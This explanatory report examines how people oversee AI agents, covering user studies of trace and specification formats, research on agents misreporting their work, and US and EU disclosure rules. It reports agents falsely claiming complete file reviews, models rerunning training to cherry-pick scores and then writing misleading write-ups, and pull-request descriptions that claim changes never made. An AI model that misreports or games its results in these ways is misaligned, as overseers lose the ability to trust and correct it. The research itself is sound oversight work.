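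Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the real task ended with a wrong answer, even though the researchers accepted any reasonable default that the participant had not ruled out. In six attempts the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

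Some participants trusted the trace over other evidence. One participant ordering food believed a log entry that listed three items in the online basket when it held only two. Another said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using an aquarium's official website.

### Steps, citations or requirements

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then wrote three kinds of summary by hand for tasks that the agent had finished. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited text justified the answer, with links from phrases to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made. For the aquarium question, a specification might look like this:

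| Type | Entry | Ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Find the price of annual passes for the family | Yes |
| Requirement | Find the daily price for an adult | Yes |
| Requirement | Find the daily price for a child aged 5 | No |
| Assumption | The child's daily ticket costs $20 | – |
| Assumption | The family lives outside Washington State | – |

The empty box and the first assumption both show the reader where the guess is. A flowchart that runs from "find prices" to "calculate saving" would not show it.

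Participants saw a question, the agent's answer and one kind of summary, and decided whether the answer was right. They could also open the full trace. Each format came with three tasks, two of which the agent had got wrong.

| | Flowchart | Cited text | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the agent was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the agent was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
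| Average time per task, seconds | 391 | 390 | 525 |

People also did best with the specification when the agent was right, so the format did not simply make them more suspicious. With the usual correction for small numbers, d' is about 0.9 for the flowchart and the cited text and 2.1 for the specification.

However, each format was tested on different tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The only correct answer in the specification format was about passes to a children's museum, and eight of the 12 participants had already worked on the almost identical aquarium question. The percentages imply that participants judged wrong answers only 23 times with each format, and that they were right nine times with the flowchart and 15 times with the specification.

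Participants took about a third longer with the specification. They consulted the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text. Some complained that the lists cut them off from the agent's process. That discomfort may have helped if it led them to recheck the evidence.

Half of the participants said they accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and carry out one step badly, as the agent did with the aquarium. Just seeing evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the summary showed support for every criterion they could think of.

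Six participants, however, praised the stated assumptions, and two used them to find errors. An assumption such as "the family lives outside Washington State" is easy to check because the user already knows whether it is true. It also shows that the agent made a choice, which a description of its actions may not. One participant valued the specification for showing what the agent had failed to find, whereas the confidence of the other formats seemed unjustified.

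### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For a final experiment, the researchers combined the best features in a new interface. It showed the full trace and a list of requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The agent's assumptions appeared below the list. Every item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the order and the tasks across participants.

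They reported the results as Hedges' g, the same measure as in the 2022 review of diagnostic reasoning tools:

g = correction × (average with new interface − average with ordinary trace) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread within the two groups. The correction factor is slightly below 1 because small samples tend to exaggerate the ratio. For example, when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 was 4.82 with the new interface and 3.64 with the ordinary trace. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the pooled standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, and multiplying by the correction factor of 0.96 gives about 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

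| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds per judgement | 233 | 221 | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Seconds, when participants caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence, when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

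The new interface did not improve the detection rate. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from a drop in false alarms from two to none. That drop would raise d' from about 1.4 to 2.2, but a change in two judgements is far too small to rely on.

Participants' confidence also became less useful as a warning of errors. With the ordinary trace, participants who accepted an answer were much more confident when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so a company could have asked them to seek a second opinion whenever they felt unsure. The new interface was designed to make checking easier, but it gave participants false assurance. They were about equally confident whether the answer they accepted was right (4.71) or wrong (4.82), so the same rule would have caught few mistakes.

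The 41 seconds saved in catching an error could be due to chance, though. The confidence interval barely excludes zero, and it was calculated as if the 22 judgements were independent, although they came from at most 12 people. Participants could search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference in accuracy between the interfaces.

The green ticks are a likely cause of the extra confidence. The researchers placed them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still received a tick. Participants therefore saw the agent's claims presented more neatly, with no independent check. One participant who found the plan, requirements and assumptions sensible concluded, "I feel the results are correct."

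Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. In one task, the agent reported that no film with the actress Isabelle Adjani met the user's conditions, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. To catch this error, a participant had to look for films that the agent might have overlooked. One participant said they trusted the agent to search completely because "I can't really check that".

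A larger experiment with a coding agent suggests that people have similar trouble with finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective without obvious signs. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed these less obvious defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defects.

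### Claims of a complete review

A required report format can help only if agents fill it in accurately. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often agents misreport what they did. Agents running on 12 models were asked to review sets of files, such as the code for a payments service, and to state how they had scoped the review, much like filling in a required field.

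The researchers then compared each report with the agent's recorded actions. They counted a file as read if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file. Every set of files was small enough for the model to process at once. The researchers also planted defects in the files.

| What the agent did and reported | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read at least part of every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
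| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents skipped files in 67.9% of runs and misled the user in 80.4% of those. Even if every agent that read all the files also said so, 409 of the 775 claims of a complete review (53%) were false. An overseer who read "all files reviewed" would have learned almost nothing about whether the agent had read them all.

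The false claims also hid missed defects. Agents that made these claims missed planted defects 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete. These agents missed more partly because many of their runs involved mathematical proofs, where the defects were hard to spot.

When their reviews were incomplete, the models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 never left the gap unmentioned but falsely claimed a complete review 59% of the time. Grok-4.6 made such claims only 10% of the time but left the gap unmentioned in 66% of cases. A stricter template might make a model state whether its review was complete, but that statement could be false, as Opus 5's often were.

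Smyth and colleagues warn against applying these rates to all work by agents. They designed the tasks to demand thorough reading because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Every version of the prompt also included the request to describe the scope, so the experiment can't show whether the request made reports more honest.

They suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits skipping files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all. OpenAI tried to counter this by training earlier models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

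### True statements that mislead

An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a new way of training AI models. Neither model came close to matching a recent human method that it had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's did not improve performance.

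Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents struggled, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Suppose a new method and the existing one both score 50 on average, and scores typically vary by 2 points from run to run. The best of ten runs with the new method will average about 53. An agent that reports only that run can truthfully state a score of 53, even though the three-point gain is luck.

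Fable wrote in its working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both agents described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work they were based on. Owen and Bye write that the reports "weren't directly untrue", but that a person would still need to check all the research carefully.

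A required field for the number of training runs could have exposed the problem, especially if software filled it in from the log. But the designer would have needed to know beforehand that the number mattered, as with the kidney result in the nitrofurantoin template.

### Descriptions of code changes

A coding agent proposes a change to a shared software project by submitting a pull request, which contains the changed code and a description for the reviewer. The reviewer can compare the description with the code, so pull requests are a good place to test whether agents describe their work accurately.

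Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Only 406 descriptions (1.7%) badly mismatched the code, and the rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. The most common problem, found in 45.4% of them, was that the description included changes the agent had never made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes.

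The true rate could be higher. A program flagged mismatches by comparing, for example, the file types mentioned in the description with those the agent changed. In a validation sample, it found only 55% of the clear mismatches that people had identified, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with mismatched descriptions and 80.0% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which produced most of the mismatches. Reviewers accepted only 3.4% of those. For the other four agents combined, the acceptance rates work out to about 62% with a mismatch and 83% without. Even this smaller gap doesn't necessarily show that reviewers catch bad descriptions, because they may have rejected the code for other reasons. Some mismatches were probably also obvious, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty changes and for phrases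 such as "I'm starting to work on it".

People write inaccurate descriptions as well. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 accepted pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. The agents' descriptions matched their code at least as well as people's did on every measure. On one scale, where 1 is a perfect match, agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93. But these scores measure similarity of wording and meaning, so a description that generally fits the code could score highly even if it claims a test that the agent never wrote. The sample also leaves out rejected pull requests, where mismatches are more common.

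Agents therefore seem to describe their code changes fairly accurately but often misreport how thoroughly they have reviewed files. The tasks and measures are too different for a direct comparison of the rates. Claims about code changes are also easier for an overseer to check, because a missing change is visible in the pull request itself. To find out whether an agent read a file, the overseer has to consult the log, since the finished review doesn't show it.

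### Whether agents push people out of oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. Agents produce more material than a person can review and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. People who no longer do the task themselves also lose the skill they need to notice a mistake. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

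Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may then train agents on approvals from tired overseers. If people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, agents will learn to write more of them, and the next overseers will have even less reason to look closely. Smyth and colleagues give a similar explanation for false claims of completeness, but neither paper tests whether this happens.

Published replies to the argument are hard to find, but Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The objection still has some merit, because several participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expected to learn with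 practice what the agent could do and where to concentrate their checks. None of the three studies lasted long enough to show whether they would.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they note that explanations can increase unwarranted trust and that no interface can cure fatigue from long sessions. The experiment with green ticks gives some support to the point about trust. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary, because it relies on future advances and training on human preferences can reward the same confident style that discourages checking.

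Their evidence for a lasting decline comes largely from research on other forms of automation and from developers' own accounts of losing focus. A company could use two of their suggestions to test for the same decline in people who oversee agents: planting known errors in agents' reports, and having overseers regularly do the task without AI. Loss of skill would be a likely cause if people who only reviewed reports caught a smaller share of the planted errors over several months, while the share held steady among those who also kept doing the task.

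## Rules that require AI systems to report in set fields

Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have also written rules about what AI developers must disclose to users. Experiments on whether these disclosures help people catch errors are hard to find. Most of the required facts describe the system in general, but an overseer has to accept or reject individual recommendations.

### Facts about a system and facts about a recommendation

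Suppose an AI system recommends antibiotics for 1,000 patients and is wrong for 50 of them. Its fact sheet correctly lists its accuracy as 95%. Because that figure is the same for every patient, it can make a doctor more or less suspicious of all the recommendations, but it can't help the doctor tell which 50 are wrong. In signal detection theory, this means the figure can change the doctor's criterion (c) but not their sensitivity (d').

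A more detailed fact sheet can help if the doctor combines it with facts about the patient. Suppose 120 of the patients have poor kidney function, and 30 of the 50 errors are in this group. A doctor who knows from the fact sheet that the system does badly with such patients can recheck those 120 recommendations, 30 of which are wrong. Among 120 recommendations chosen at random, only about six would be wrong.

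But the doctor first has to know which patients have poor kidney function. In the nitrofurantoin case, a doctor who trusted the March result in the AI's report would put the patient in the wrong group. The doctor could catch the error only by seeing the October result, which a general description of the system could not include.

The table shows how four legal provisions differ, with their status in early December 2026.

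| Provision | What the developer provides | Who receives it | What it describes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health records rule (HTI-1) | Up to 31 facts about a predictive tool | Users of certified record software | The system | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| US test for exempting software from medical device rules | The basis for each recommendation | Health professionals | Both | In force, with guidance revised in January 2026 |
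| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for use | The organisation that uses the system | Mainly the system | Delay agreed, to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The means to understand, override and stop the system | The people assigned to oversee it | Both, with no set fields | Same as Article 13 |

### The American fact sheet and its repeal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic record software. Certification is voluntary, but some Medicare programmes require hospitals and doctors to use certified software. In a 2021 survey cited in the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians reported having it.

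ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) revised the requirements for certified software that supports clinical decisions. If the software came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, the developer had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists their main subjects, including who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks.

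Developers could display these facts directly or put them behind a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), so the facts did not have to appear beside a recommendation. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that developers had to provide them for any predictive tool they supplied as part of a certified product, even if another company had built it. A hospital that bought a separate tool elsewhere might therefore not have received these facts.

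In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and the AI fact sheet. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final version removes only 14 criteria but still removes the fact sheet. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, adds that developers will no longer have to keep the source attributes up to date or show that they manage the risks of their predictive tools.

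ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. By then, hospitals will have had the right to these fact sheets for about two years.

### The FDA's independent-review test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports health professionals' decisions if it meets several conditions. One is that it must not analyse medical images, so the radiology systems described earlier don't qualify. Another is that it must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

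This test doesn't require developers to explain recommendations, but it gives them a reason to make software that a doctor can check. Software that meets the test is exempt from the rules for medical devices, which may involve an FDA review before sale. Developers can still sell software that doesn't meet it if they follow those rules.

The FDA's guidance on the test recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the information the software needs, its logic and the evidence that it works. Besides these facts about the system, it recommends showing relevant facts about the individual patient and warning of missing or unusual data. In the nitrofurantoin case, a warning that the latest kidney result was missing could have exposed the error.

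In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software had generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes independent review more important, because a doctor who sees only one drug has no list of alternatives that might prompt them to reconsider.

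The test covers only what a doctor is able to review, not whether the doctor reviews it. People can miss errors that are easy to check, as they did in the experiment with photographs of meals. However, the guidance treats software for urgent decisions as a device, because a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the reasons.

### Instructions and oversight under the EU AI Act

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and AI that ranks job applicants. Under Article 13, the developer must give instructions to the organisation that uses the system. These include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

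Article 13 also requires developers to design the system so that users can interpret its output. A developer might therefore show reasons for each recommendation, but the article does not prescribe fields for them. Article 14, on human oversight, does not prescribe fields either. It requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. A developer could try to achieve this with a template, a training course or a different screen design.

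The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. That timetable still leaves time to test oversight designs before the duties apply.

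A separate provision, Article 86, gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the main elements of an individual decision. A rejected applicant could use the explanation to challenge a mistake, but it goes to the applicant after the decision, so it doesn't help the recruiter make that decision.

### How Article 14 becomes a form

An open-ended duty can still become a list of boxes to complete, because a company needs some way to show that it has complied. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to write such a list for systems that extract information from CVs, score how well each applicant fits a job and produce a shortlist for a human recruiter.

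The researchers divided Articles 9 to 15 and an annex on technical documentation into 94 requirements and wrote 488 questions about them. Developers answer the questions with evidence such as test results, and a compliance team uses the answers to judge whether the system meets every requirement. Article 14 accounts for eight of the requirements and 40 of the questions. The table paraphrases three of them.

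| Duty | Question for the developer | What an answer could leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers stay aware of automation bias | What information do overseers receive to reduce it? | Whether recruiters still accept wrong scores |
| Overseers interpret the output correctly | What tools help them do so? | Whether recruiters use the tools |
| Overseers can override the output | How does the system record overrides? | Whether the scores they changed were wrong |

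Some of the questions could lead to improvements. One is what information the recruiter receives in each case. A developer might answer by linking each part of an applicant's score to the relevant lines of the CV, so that the recruiter could see if the AI had overlooked a degree. Another is whether an AI model wrote the explanations and, if so, whether the developer has considered that they may be unreliable. A question under Article 13 is how the system shows recruiters that two applicants' scores are too close to separate.

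But none of the 40 questions covers the share of wrong scores that recruiters catch. The closest, under Article 13, are about how the developer checks that users interpret the output correctly, such as by surveying them, and how often the developer tests this. Surveys would be a weak check because people in several of the earlier experiments preferred designs that did not make them more accurate. A developer could instead give recruiters a shortlist with a few planted errors, such as a CV whose most recent job the AI had missed, and measure the detection and false alarm rates.

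Without a test like that, a company could answer all 488 questions and learn little about its recruiters' oversight. Ontario's hospitals similarly reported near-universal use of the surgical checklist without showing that teams had done the checks. Punzi and colleagues want their questions to make developers think as well as to collect evidence, and they leave empirical testing of the list to future work.

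Developers may also be unable to answer some questions. Many recruitment systems run on another company's language model, and the Act entitles the developer to only part of the technical documentation that company must prepare for regulators. Trade secrecy can restrict the developer's access further. The developer is still legally responsible for the finished system, and might fill the gaps by copying the model maker's general claims. Punzi and colleagues point to contracts between the companies as one way to get more information.

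### Buyers, auditors and courts

The best argument for fact sheets is that bedside doctors were never their main readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that many commenters on HTI-5 opposed the repeal, and that some argued the sheets served the hospital staff who buy AI tools and monitor their safety. For example, a buyer choosing between two sepsis alerts can ask which maker tested its alert on patients like the hospital's own. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* describes a checklist for new clinical AI tools that requires the source attributes.

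An auditor can also compare the accuracy stated on the sheet with the tool's results a year later. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs; systemic oversight, in which someone watches for problems across many cases; and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. Average accuracy is essential for systemic oversight but of little use for real-time oversight, such as checking today's prescription.

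Fact sheets might help courts decide who was responsible for harm. If a sheet warned that a tool did badly in patients with poor kidney function, a hospital that used it on them anyway would have to explain why. If the developer knew about the weakness and left it out, the hospital would have a stronger complaint against it. But the blame could fall on the doctor instead. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A doctor would be in that position if they received a general warning about kidney function but not the patient's latest kidney test result.

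### Burden and use at the bedside

ONC gave several reasons for removing the fact sheet, including the burden on developers. The health department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. Pennic explains that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely from 2027, at a discount rate of 7% ($108.1 million / 0.07 ≈ $1,544 million). That total also covers the other criteria that ONC removed or revised, so it doesn't show what the fact sheets cost.

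Another reason was that clinicians rarely opened the sheets while caring for patients. When ONC proposed the repeal, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Published counts of how often clinicians opened the sheets are hard to find, and so are experiments testing whether reading one changes a clinician's decision.

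ONC's claim is plausible, since busy doctors rarely follow links they don't need. But the fact that doctors rarely opened the sheets is only weak evidence that the sheets were useless. A sheet is the same for every patient, so a doctor who read it when the tool arrived would have little reason to open it again. A better test would be to tell half of a group of doctors that a tool does badly in patients with poor kidney function, then measure how well each half distinguishes the tool's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones in those patients.

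ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. This argument is less convincing for tools that pass the FDA's independent-review test. The FDA exempts these tools from device regulation partly on the grounds that a doctor can check them, so the doctor becomes a main safeguard against their errors.

From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends doing so, and asking again whenever the developer updates the model. Large hospitals can probably insist on this more easily than small ones.

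Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often their staff override an AI tool, and gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' reviews raised the approval rate to 84%. If clinicians left all of the AI's approvals in place, they approved 58% of the requests it had not (22 of every 38). A general statement of the tool's accuracy might not have revealed this. The figures don't show how many of the AI's approvals were wrong, or whether clinicians were always right to overrule it.
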